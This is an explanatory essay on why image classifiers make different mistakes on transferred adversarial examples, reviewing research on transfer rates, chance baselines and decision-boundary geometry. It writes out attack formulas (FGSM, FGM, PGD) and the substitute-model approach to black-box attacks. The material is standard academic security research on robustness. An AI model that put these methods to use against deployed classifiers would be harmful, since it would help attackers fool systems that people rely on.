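# Why similar neural networks make different mistakes on the same adversarial example, whatever the perturbation size

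## Adversarial examples and how they pass from one model to another

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Researchers have studied the effect most in image classifiers, which may label a picture of a cat as a dog or a frog after changes too faint for a person to notice. An example computed on one model (the source model) often fools another that was not used to compute it (the target model). This is called transfer, and most studies of it measure only whether the target model errs. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) compared the wrong classes the models gave. They found that two image classifiers with the same architecture, training data and initial weights could still make different errors on the same altered image, and that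 larger alterations did not reduce the share of such cases.

### From pixels to a class

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard research set of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit because softmax preserves the order of the scores.

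Suppose a three-class classifier gives a photograph logits of 4.1 for cat, 3.8 for dog and 0.2 for frog. Softmax turns these into probabilities of roughly 57%, 42% and 1%, so the predicted class is "cat". An attacker who can raise the dog logit by 0.4 without changing the others changes the prediction to "dog".

An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class. A decision boundary is the surface between two regions, where the two highest logits are equal. An adversarial example is a point just across a boundary from the original image. With more than two classes, there are also boundaries between the wrong classes. Outside the "cat" region, for example, another boundary separates "dog" from "frog". Two networks could have nearly the same boundary around "cat" but assign different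 classes to the points beyond it.

### How large is a small change?

The attacker works under a limit, written ε, on the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′. Two ways of measuring that distance matter here, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe both in plain terms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number:

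‖x′ − x‖∞ = max over i of |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance:

‖x′ − x‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

An ℓ∞ limit applies to each colour value separately. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 4/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to four levels, or 1.6% of the full range. A mid-grey of 128 can end anywhere from 124 to 132. At 16/255, it can end anywhere from 112 to 144. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) follow common practice in using 16/255 in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of transfer attacks.

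The ℓ2 norm limits the combined change to all the values in an image. With ε = 1.0, an attacker could change a single colour value from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone, or change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 4.6 levels out of 255 each. In the supplement to *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), the published version of their study, Waseda and colleagues give ε = 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 5.0 for STL-10, whose images are 96 by 96 pixels. Spread evenly, the STL-10 limit allows a change of about 7.7 levels per value, less than twice the CIFAR-10 figure, although ε is five times as large. A value of ε therefore means little without the norm and the image size. Neither norm matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede.

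### Computing the change

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss L(x, y), a number that is large when the network gives a low probability to the correct class y for an image x. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. To choose the adjustment, the attacker uses the gradient ∇ₓL(x, y), which lists how fast the loss rises as each number in x increases. Backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients for training, also computes this one efficiently.

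Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every number by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

They argued that such a crude step works because the input has so many dimensions. Suppose, in the example above, that the gap between the dog and cat scores were a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, with every weight of size 0.1. Moving each input by 4/255 in the direction that reduces the gap would shift it by 3,072 × 0.1 × 4/255, or about 4.8, far more than the original difference of 0.3. If the directions were random, most of the small shifts would cancel and the gap would typically move by less than 0.1. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same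 reasoning to apply.

The fast gradient method (FGM) is the version for the ℓ2 norm. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, write it as a step of length ε straight along the gradient:

x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓL(x, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂

Both formulas describe a non-targeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. Nothing in them names a wrong class; the image ends up in whatever region lies in the direction of rising loss. In a targeted attack the attacker picks one wrong class t, the chosen class, and succeeds only if the model outputs t. The formula then uses the loss for t, and the sign flips because the attacker wants that loss to fall:

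x′ = x − ε · ∇ₓL(x, t) / ‖∇ₓL(x, t)‖₂

A single step relies on a gradient measured at the starting image, which may point the wrong way a short distance further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and measures the gradient afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. They wrote it for the ℓ∞ norm; for ℓ2, with step length α, it reads

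xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · ∇ₓL(xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₖ, y)‖₂ )

and the targeted version again replaces y with t and plus with minus. The symbol Π stands for projection. If a step has carried the image further than ε from the original, projection pulls it straight back to distance ε; under ℓ∞, it clips each number to its own allowance. Waseda and colleagues ran ten steps of length ε/5. Ten such steps in a straight line would cover twice the permitted distance, so the attack can reach the edge of the allowed set and then go on searching along it.

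An image usually has many different adversarial examples close by, even for a single network. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were nearly equal, but the end points lay far apart, in almost perpendicular directions.

Taking several small steps instead of one makes an attack much stronger against the source model but, in its basic form, often weaker against other models. Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on 1,000 images at ε = 16/255. The one-step sign method fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the images and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on 54.6%. With ten smaller steps, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% and VGG-16 on 36.5%. It fooled ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different design, on only 7.5%. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had already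 reported tests that suggested such a trade-off. Dong and colleagues attributed it to overfitting, in which the repeated attack settles on a perturbation that exploits the peculiarities of one network. They reduced the problem by averaging gradients across steps, and later attacks have improved transfer considerably more.

### White boxes, black boxes and substitutes

Every formula above uses the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the network's weights. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks cover a range of cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

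A black-box attacker can still work by trial and error, sending the target model slightly different images and watching how its scores or labels change. NIST reports that recent methods of this sort often need fewer than 1,000 queries, but the system's owner may notice the queries, charge for them or cap them. Transfer avoids this trial and error. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute network for a similar task, called the source model here, and uses white-box access to its gradients to compute adversarial examples. The attacker then submits the finished images to the target. How well this works depends on how far the two models share weaknesses.

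### The discovery of transfer

People deliberately evaded classifiers before modern neural networks existed. NIST traces adversarial examples for spam filters to 2004. It credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 that gradients make such examples easy to compute. One of these groups, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and reported that an example made to fool one model can also fool another.

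The researchers had expected a minimal perturbation not to fool other networks, because its exact pattern seemed to be an accident of one training run. To test this, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one network on the second. For each network, they then searched for the smallest distortions that would make it misclassify the test images, and tested the distorted images on the other two networks.

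At the smallest sufficient distortion, the transfer between halves was modest. Networks trained on one half of the images misclassified 5.1% to 8.2% of the examples made on a network trained on the other half, compared with about 2% of unaltered test images and 2.2% to 2.6% of images with random noise of similar size. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the same distortions from a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, the error rates across halves rose to between 22% and 50%. Random noise of that larger size still caused errors on fewer than 3% of images. The errors therefore came mainly from the direction of the change, and much of its effect carried over to a network that shared no training images with the first.

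A natural explanation for the jump between the two distortion sizes is geometric. A minimal adversarial example is just across the source model's decision boundary, so a target model whose boundary is slightly further out still classifies it correctly. A larger perturbation in the same direction crosses both boundaries. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) later measured the boundaries of different models and found that they were close together in arbitrary directions, including harmless ones.

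The usual measures of transfer record only whether the target model makes a mistake. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define the most popular one, the fooling rate, as the fraction of examples that fool the target model among those that fooled the source model. The target model counts as fooled whether it repeats the source model's mistake or makes a different one.

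In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues briefly examined whether models fooled by the same adversarial example give the same wrong answer. They computed adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to two simpler classifiers. When both models in a pair erred, one of the simpler classifiers chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the other did so 54.3% of the time. They focused on explaining this agreement, and suggested that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same underlying linear classifier, though they acknowledged that this did not cover every mistake. The disagreement in the remaining 15.4% and 45.7% of cases might have arisen only because the models were of such different kinds, in which case it should fade as the models become more alike.

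## Same mistake, different mistake, no mistake: definitions and fair baselines

Before anyone can say how often two models disagree, they have to decide which images to count. Waseda and colleagues start with images that both models classify correctly. Call the source model F₁, the target model F₂, the original image x and its correct class y, so that F₁(x) = F₂(x) = y. An attack on F₁ turns x into x′, and they keep x′ only if F₁ now gives some wrong class y₁. The target model's answer to x′ then has one of three outcomes:

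- unfooled, if F₂(x′) = y
- same mistake, if F₂(x′) = y₁
- different mistake, if F₂(x′) is any other class

Suppose the source model labels an altered image of a cat "dog". A target model makes no mistake if it labels the image "cat", the same mistake if it labels it "dog", and a different mistake if it labels it "frog".

Both conditions on the images are needed. If F₂ already misclassified the original cat, its error on the altered version would not be evidence about transfer. If F₁ still classified the altered version correctly, there would be no wrong class to compare with. In their main experiments, Waseda and colleagues were stricter and used 2,000 test images that every model in the comparison classified correctly, so all the target models were tested on the same images.

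A network can classify an image correctly but misclassify it after a change that isn't adversarial. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) took 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly from ImageNet, a research collection with 1,000 classes. Random noise or a change of contrast changed at least one network's answer on about half of them. When a target model misclassifies such an image, the attack on the source model may have had little to do with the error.

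The three outcomes only partly match the older measures of transfer. Same and different mistakes together make up the fooled cases, and their proportion is the usual non-targeted transfer rate. Targeted transfer is narrower because the target model must predict the class the attacker chose. It counts as a same mistake only if the source model also predicted that class. Suppose an attacker aims for "frog". If both models predict "dog", they make the same mistake, but the targeted attack fails. If the source model predicts "dog" and the target model predicts "frog", the attacker gets the intended result, but the models make different mistakes.

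### Two measures of disagreement

Write U, D and S for the numbers of unfooled cases, different mistakes and same mistakes. Disagreement can then mean either of two fractions:

different-mistake ratio = D / (U + D + S)

disagreement share = D / (D + S)

The ratio covers every example that fooled the source model, while the share covers only those that fooled both models. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as shown by the following invented figures for 1,000 images that fooled the source model at each of two perturbation sizes.

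| | Smaller ε | Larger ε |
|---|---|---|
| Unfooled | 700 | 400 |
| Different mistake | 100 | 120 |
| Same mistake | 200 | 480 |
| Different-mistake ratio | 10% | 12% |
| Disagreement share | 33% | 20% |

With the larger perturbation, the ratio of different mistakes to all images rises slightly. But the number of images that fool the target model doubles, from 300 to 600, and most of the additional ones produce the same mistake, so different mistakes make up a smaller share of the images that fool it. The larger perturbation therefore brought the models' errors closer together if we measure by the share, but not if we measure by the ratio. Waseda and colleagues report the ratio, so their finding that larger perturbations do not reduce different mistakes applies to the ratio.

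The ratio suits someone who wants to know what will happen to an image sent to the target model. The share is the better guide to whether two models divide up the wrong classes in the same way, though it becomes unreliable when few examples fool the target model at all. A simple identity connects them:

same-mistake ratio = fooled ratio × (1 − disagreement share)

In the invented figures, this gives 20% = 30% × 67% for the smaller perturbation and 48% = 60% × 80% for the larger. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) splits the ordinary errors of language models in much the same way, into how often two models fail together and how often they give the same wrong answer when they do. It starts from a wider set, which includes every case where at least one of the two models is wrong.

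Goodfellow and colleagues reported both measures of agreement in 2014. On MNIST, they attacked a maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, and compared its errors with those of two simpler classifiers. When the maxout network and softmax regression, which has a single layer of weighted sums, both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives a class a high score only near a learned central point, the figure was 54.3%. Across all the examples that fooled the maxout network, including those the simpler classifier got right, agreement was 54.6% for softmax regression and 16.0% for the RBF network.

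Dividing one pair of figures by the other implies that softmax regression erred on about 65% of the examples and the RBF network on about 29%. Their different-mistake ratios were therefore similar, at about 10% and 13%, while their disagreement shares were 15% and 46%. The RBF network classified most of the examples correctly, but when it failed, it made a different mistake three times as often as softmax regression did. These derived numbers are approximate because Goodfellow and colleagues do not mention removing digits that the simpler classifiers had misclassified before perturbation.

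### How much agreement chance would produce

Even two unrelated models will sometimes give the same wrong answer. With K classes, there are K − 1 wrong answers. If each model picked one with equal probability and independently of the other, they would agree with probability 1/(K − 1), which is 11% for ten classes, about 1% for 100 and 0.1% for 1,000. By this standard, agreement of 54.3% on ten digits is very high.

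The standard is too low, however, because attacked images do not spread evenly over the wrong classes. *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that, under a non-targeted attack on MNIST, 53.5% of the misclassified fours were labelled as nines and 39.3% of the misclassified zeros as sixes. Hou, Han and Li (2022) found in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* that a non-targeted PGD attack on CIFAR-10 caused almost half of the dogs to be classified as cats. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) averaged the errors of 19 CIFAR-10 models, most of them trained to resist attack, in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, and also saw confusion mainly within pairs of classes.

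Hou and colleagues trace this to the loss that the attack uses. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss pushes the image towards every wrong class at once, but it weights each class by the probability the model currently gives it. In the earlier photograph, with probabilities of 57% for cat, 42% for dog and 1% for frog, nearly all of the weight on wrong classes falls on "dog". An attack with no target class therefore mostly pushes the image towards the wrong class that the model already gives the highest probability. If that class is the same for two models, they will often make the same mistake, even if they have nothing else in common.

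A better baseline allows for this. For images of a given class, let pⱼ be the fraction of the source model's errors that fall in wrong class j, and qⱼ the same fraction for the target model. If the two models err independently, they agree with probability

Σⱼ pⱼ qⱼ

Suppose both models label half of their misclassified dog images "cat" and spread the rest evenly over the other eight wrong classes in CIFAR-10. If their wrong labels are independent, the chance that they match on a dog both models misclassify is 0.5² + 8 × 0.0625², or about 28%. That is about two and a half times the 11% expected if all nine wrong classes were equally likely.

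Errors can also be lopsided for reasons other than lookalike classes. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an attack that alters ImageNet photographs with a small image filter. At one setting, 40% of the successful attacks on a ResNet made it predict "window screen". If two models both did this, their wrong answers would match by chance at least 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 0.1% if every wrong class were equally likely.

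The value 1/(K − 1) is correct in one common situation, when the source model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. Every pⱼ is then 1/(K − 1), so the sum is also 1/(K − 1), whatever the target model does. A targeted attack produces roughly this spread when the attacker picks a wrong class at random for each image and the source model ends up predicting that class.

### A hundred kinds of aircraft

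This matters for an experiment in which Waseda and colleagues made it as easy as they could for models to make different mistakes. They used FGVC-Aircraft, a set of 10,000 aircraft photographs labelled with 100 variants, such as the Boeing 737-700. They reasoned that with so many similar classes, two models should often give different wrong answers unless the attack pushes them strongly towards one particular class.

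They computed adversarial examples on ResNet-18 and tested them on VGG-16, choosing the class for each targeted attack at random. Among the examples that fooled VGG-16, the share of same mistakes was 9.4% for the one-step gradient method (FGM), 6.0% for PGD and 9.8% for the momentum method of Dong and colleagues. The networks therefore made different mistakes on 90% to 94% of these examples, but they agreed six to ten times as often as the roughly 1% expected by chance.

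That multiple is less reliable when the attack fails to make the source model predict the chosen class. Waseda and colleagues count any example that fools the source model, including those aimed at a dissimilar class that only reached one similar to the original. The 1% baseline is too low for those examples. A single-step attack is more likely to fall short in this way than an iterative one, so the figures for PGD and the momentum method are better evidence that some of the push towards a particular class transferred to the other model.

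Non-targeted attacks caused the same mistakes at a much higher rate. Waseda and colleagues take this as a sign that the altered images contained patterns of specific classes. That explanation needs its own test. Part of the agreement must come from both networks confusing classes that look alike, which a 1% baseline does not account for.

Their breakdown of the different mistakes supports this. Under the non-targeted one-step attack, the two models' wrong answers tended to be different variants from the same manufacturer. Under the targeted version, they more often came from different manufacturers. A count of different mistakes therefore does not distinguish cases where the models nearly agree from cases where they diverge completely.

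### Correcting for chance

Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, propose a measure called misclassification agreement, which builds in a correction. They take only the images that both models misclassify and compute

MA = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and pₑ is the rate expected if the models erred independently, calculated from how often each model gives each class. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The statistic is Cohen's kappa, a standard way to compare two people's judgements, applied here to errors. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare image classifiers with people, and adds the agreement between one person and another as an upper reference point.

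The correction can underestimate chance agreement when classes come in lookalike pairs, because it pools the errors from all the correct classes. If the ten classes of CIFAR-10 formed five such pairs, and both models treated each pair as they treated dogs and cats above, every class would receive a tenth of all the errors. The formula would then give pₑ = 10%, although independent models would agree 28% of the time. An observed agreement of 67% would score 0.63 instead of 0.54. Computing the baseline separately for each correct class fixes this, provided each class has enough errors.

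To compare two language models, Tieman and Markou set a separate baseline for each multiple-choice question by measuring how often pairs of other models pick the same wrong answer. They found that two different models' wrong answers coincided up to 3.2 times as often as 1/(K − 1) predicts. One could do the same for images with a large enough collection of networks. But a score of zero would then mean that two networks agree as often as other networks do on the same image, which could still be very often.

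### Is another breed of dog a different answer?

The problem of similar classes is especially acute in ImageNet, where more than a tenth of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied which classes networks assign to adversarial examples that transfer to them. They used the 19,025 photographs mentioned above and the same seven networks, five convolutional and two vision transformers. They attacked each network with PGD (at an ℓ∞ limit of 38/255) and with the Carlini and Wagner attack, targeting a random class each time, and tested the images on the other six networks during the attack. This produced 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled another network.

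Of these errors, 71% fell in the five classes that the target model had ranked highest for the unaltered photograph. The correct class always ranked first, so that 71% was spread over only four wrong classes. The top two wrong classes alone accounted for 59.6%. If errors were spread evenly over all the wrong classes, four classes would receive 0.4%.

The attacker chose a class at random, so it was seldom among those four. In most of these cases, then, the target model predicted one of its own runners-up instead of the chosen class that the source model predicted, which is a different mistake by Waseda and colleagues' definition. Such a mistake shows that the perturbation weakened the evidence for the correct class, but not that the target model responded to the patterns of the attacker's class.

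The design probably raises the 71% somewhat, because the experimenters saved the examples with the smallest perturbation that changed the answer, and the nearest boundary usually leads to a similar class. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, found an extreme case of this with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest sufficient change. In 10,000 images, it never pushed the correct class below third place, and it nearly always swapped only the first and second choices. PGD, which uses its full perturbation allowance, pushed the correct class much further down.

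The results for groups of related classes are equally lopsided. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, most of them dog breeds, and 84.6% of the adversarial examples made from canine photographs were classified as another canine. An even spread would give 13%. Group size alone does not explain this, since 71.4% of the examples made from birds were classified as other birds, although birds have only 59 classes, and 51.3% of those made from cats and their relatives stayed within a group of 13. The effect also appears when perturbations are not kept small. Mopuri and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, directly with full-strength PGD and report that more than 85% of dog photographs were classified as another breed.

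Whether two networks really disagree when they name different dog breeds depends on the purpose of the count. Ozbulak and colleagues doubt that mistaking one brown dog for another should count as much as misreading a road sign, and call many such errors plausible misclassifications. One remedy is to ignore small errors. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) describes an earlier proposal to count an adversarial example only if the answer falls outside the correct class's broader group. Mopuri and colleagues instead set a threshold on how close two class names are in WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a hierarchy of meanings, and let the threshold vary with the use of the system.

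Neither remedy fully captures which classes are similar to a network. DeepFool made GoogLeNet confuse brain coral with jackfruit, which are far apart in any hierarchy based on meaning but have similar bumpy surfaces. Mopuri and colleagues derived class similarities from the networks' weights and found them nearly the same in all four networks they tested, so different models are likely to share this kind of confusion too.

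Someone assessing harm can reasonably treat a confusion between breeds as no error, but it should count when testing whether two networks draw the same boundaries, because terrier and spaniel are separate classes and the networks have placed the image on different sides of the line between them. Where the labels form a hierarchy, as they do for aircraft and dogs, researchers can easily report the disagreement share at both levels. If it falls sharply when breeds or variants are merged, most of the disagreement was over fine detail. This is less of a worry for the main results on similar networks, which come from datasets with only ten classes. The closest pairs in CIFAR-10 are cat and dog, or car and truck, which people can easily tell apart.

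## How similar two networks can be and still disagree

For simple classifiers, similarity has one clear meaning. A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Its gradient is the same at every point, namely the list of weights w, and its decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to w. If an attacker moves an image a distance ε along the weights of one classifier, the score of a second classifier changes by

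ε · ‖w₂‖₂ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two lists of weights. The smaller the angle, the more of the attack carries over. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves a result of this kind, in which transfer between linear models depends directly on how similar they are.

Two deep networks can be similar in one respect and different in another. They may have the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers) but different training data, or the same data but different random starting weights. After training, researchers can also compare where the networks' decision boundaries lie, which way their gradients point and how well each network resists attack.

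### From another architecture to the same initial weights

Waseda and colleagues compared networks at several levels of similarity on three datasets with ten classes each: CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small grey-scale pictures of clothing. For Fashion-MNIST they trained four small networks, two with only fully connected layers and two that begin with convolutional layers. For the colour photographs they used larger convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, the source models were ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-16, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121. The target models ranged from less to more similar:

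- a network with another architecture
- a network with the same architecture but different initial weights
- a network with the same architecture and initial weights, trained on the same images in a different order
- the source model itself at an earlier point in its training

Networks with the same initial weights differed only because of the random order of the training images and, in networks with dropout, the random choice of which units to switch off at each step. The earlier version of a CIFAR-10 source model was its state after 80 of 100 passes through the training images. Training cut the size of the weight updates to a tenth at the 50th pass, so the last 20 passes probably changed the network only a little.

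The attacks were FGM and ten-step PGD, each in targeted and non-targeted versions. The ℓ2 limit was 1.0 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5.0 for STL-10. A change of 1.0 spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a Fashion-MNIST image is about 9 levels out of 255 per pixel, twice the figure for CIFAR-10.

When an example fooled both models, they usually made the same mistake. Target models that were fooled more often also repeated the source model's mistake more often, with a correlation above 0.99 between the two ratios. That correlation is partly built in, because the fooled cases include the same mistakes. Suppose the fooled ratio had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across target models, and the different-mistake ratio had a standard deviation of 3 points and was uncorrelated with it. The same-mistake ratio is the fooled ratio minus the different-mistake ratio, so its correlation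 with the fooled ratio would be 1/√(1 + (3/25)²), or 0.993. The high correlation mainly reflects how little the different-mistake ratio varies between target models. The better evidence for a shared direction of error is that most mistakes were the same even though there were ten classes.

Even the most similar networks made different mistakes. On STL-10, about 20% of the examples from a targeted one-step attack led to different mistakes in two networks with the same architecture and initial weights. The share of examples on which the two networks disagreed at all must be at least as high. The 20% figure comes from one dataset and one kind of attack, and both may have raised it. STL-10 has only 5,000 training images, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so chance may have more influence on what a network learns. A single targeted step also often fails to reach the chosen class, and the image may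 then end up close to several wrong classes.

A low ratio of different mistakes does not mean that two networks are similar. In another experiment, Waseda and colleagues ran a targeted PGD attack on ResNet-18 with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and fooled it on 4,586. VGG-16 misclassified 676 of these, 250 of them as a different wrong class from ResNet-18's. The different-mistake ratio was therefore only 5.5%, far below the 20% for the closely matched STL-10 networks, although the datasets and attacks differ. The ratio was low mainly because the attack seldom fooled VGG-16. Among the images VGG-16 misclassified, the disagreement share was 37%.

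The experiment also included DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which look for the smallest change that fools a network. Their examples hardly transferred, and failed even on the source model's own version from the 80th training pass, so the last fifth of training had moved the boundary far enough to undo them. A network's exact boundary therefore shifts even late in training, when its accuracy and general behaviour have largely settled.

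### Measuring the gap between two boundaries

To rank the target models by similarity, Waseda and colleagues used a distance measure from Tramèr and colleagues. It starts from an image x and moves in a straight line along v, the direction of the source model's gradient, scaled to length one. For any model f, let d(f, x) be the distance at which its answer first changes:

d(f, x) = the smallest ε > 0 for which f(x + ε · v) ≠ y

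The distance between two models is the average gap between these values over N images:

Dist(F₁, F₂) = (1/N) · Σₓ |d(F₁, x) − d(F₂, x)|

If the source model stops classifying an image as "cat" after a distance of 0.4 and the target model does so after 0.7, that image contributes a gap of 0.3. A one-step attack with ε = 1.0 then crosses both boundaries.

Tramèr and colleagues trained two simple classifiers (a logistic regression and a support vector machine) and a neural network on MNIST. They measured the gap between two models' decision boundaries in three directions from an image: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class and towards a random input. The boundary was nearest in the adversarial direction and farthest in the random one. For most pairs of models, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either of them.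 For two neural networks, the average distance to the source model's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64 and the average gap was 0.32. A perturbation of about 2 would therefore typically cross both boundaries, and the attacks used perturbations of size 5.

Waseda and colleagues found that this distance predicted how often attacks transferred, but part of that result follows from the definition. The non-targeted FGM attack moves the image along v, the same line used to measure the distance. It therefore fools the target model whenever d(F₂, x) is smaller than ε, unless the line has re-entered the correct region by that point. This means that the distance and the fooled ratio summarize nearly the same numbers for this attack. PGD and targeted attacks leave the line, so they provide a more independent test, but each correlation on CIFAR-10 was calculated from only seven target models.

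For different mistakes, the measure has a more basic limit: it records where the correct class ends and ignores which class comes next.

Repeated training runs suggest that the position of the decision boundary is fairly stable. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) trained each of its MNIST models from five random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. The size of the perturbation needed to fool the model varied less between seeds for a given image than between images for a single seed. The test covered only a simple dataset and measured how far away the boundary was, not which class lay beyond it.

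Other measures do not use the attack direction. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) uses the probability that two training runs of the same algorithm give different answers to an ordinary image, which is often well above zero. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) trained ResNets repeatedly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and found substantial disagreement between runs, mostly on images that a network had misclassified but also on some it had classified correctly. Networks that share an architecture and training data therefore disagree to some extent even without an attack. Waseda and colleagues used only images that every model classified correctly, so the different mistakes they counted are in addition to this ordinary disagreement.

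Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared networks' internal activity using centred kernel alignment, a score that is high when images that produce similar activity in one network also do so in the other. Across many convolutional networks, the average score was a moderate 0.45, and all the pairs fell between 0.32 and 0.57. The link between similarity and transfer was uneven. A statistical model could predict the success of some transferred attacks with over 90% accuracy, but the results changed with the subset of data. Hwang, Chun and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, use transfer itself as the measure of similarity. This may be useful for comparing designs, but it cannot test whether similar networks share weaknesses, because it assumes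 that they do.

### What a two-dimensional slice shows

Researchers map the space around an image to see which classes lie beyond the boundary. They choose two directions at right angles, add different amounts of each to the image and colour every point by the class the network assigns to it. Waseda and colleagues mapped several CIFAR-10 images this way, including one of a bird, with the source model's attack direction as the horizontal axis. They also drew maps showing where a pair of networks would make the same mistake, where they would make different mistakes and where the target model would not be fooled. Each unit on the axes is an ℓ2 distance of 0.02, so a one-step attack with ε = 1.0 ends 50 units from the centre.

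The method comes from earlier work on larger networks. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) mapped how five networks classified images near an ImageNet photograph of an anemone fish. The networks were VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. One axis of the map followed the gradient of VGG-16, and the other followed a random direction.

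In this slice, the boundaries around "anemone fish" lined up well across all five networks. Along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets first switched to the same wrong class, "orange". Farther from the photograph, the networks assigned different classes to the same points, and even the three ResNets disagreed with each other.

If two networks give different wrong classes at a single point on a two-dimensional slice, then an input that causes different mistakes exists at that distance from the image. The slice cannot show how common such inputs are, because it covers only two dimensions out of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and about 150,000 for a typical ImageNet network. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples* found at most 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in its slice. The distance to the boundary in one direction also reveals little about the distance in other directions, since the boundary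 around a correctly classified image is "far from being spherical" (*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, 2021).

The choice of axes also matters, because attackers rarely move in a random direction. PGD computes a new gradient at each step, so its path soon leaves the plane of the map. If two networks make different mistakes over a tenth of the map's area, an attack won't necessarily cause different mistakes a tenth of the time.

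### Similar architectures, perpendicular gradients

In tests on 100 images, Liu and colleagues found little sign that attacks transfer especially well between the three ResNets, even though these differ mainly in depth. ResNet-50 correctly classified 17% of the non-targeted examples made on VGG-16, 18% of those made on ResNet-152 and 21% of those made on ResNet-101. VGG-16 was thus at least as good a source model as either larger ResNet. GoogLeNet was a worse one, as ResNet-50 correctly classified 34% of the examples made on it.

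These perturbations were very large, typically changing each colour value by about 23 levels out of 255. Most examples fooled every network, so any effect of similarity would be hard to see, and each percentage point was only one image. With a one-step attack of about the same size, the two larger ResNets were slightly better sources than VGG-16, leaving 13% and 11% of images correctly classified, compared with 15% for VGG-16. The experiment therefore does not rule out a modest benefit from a shared design.

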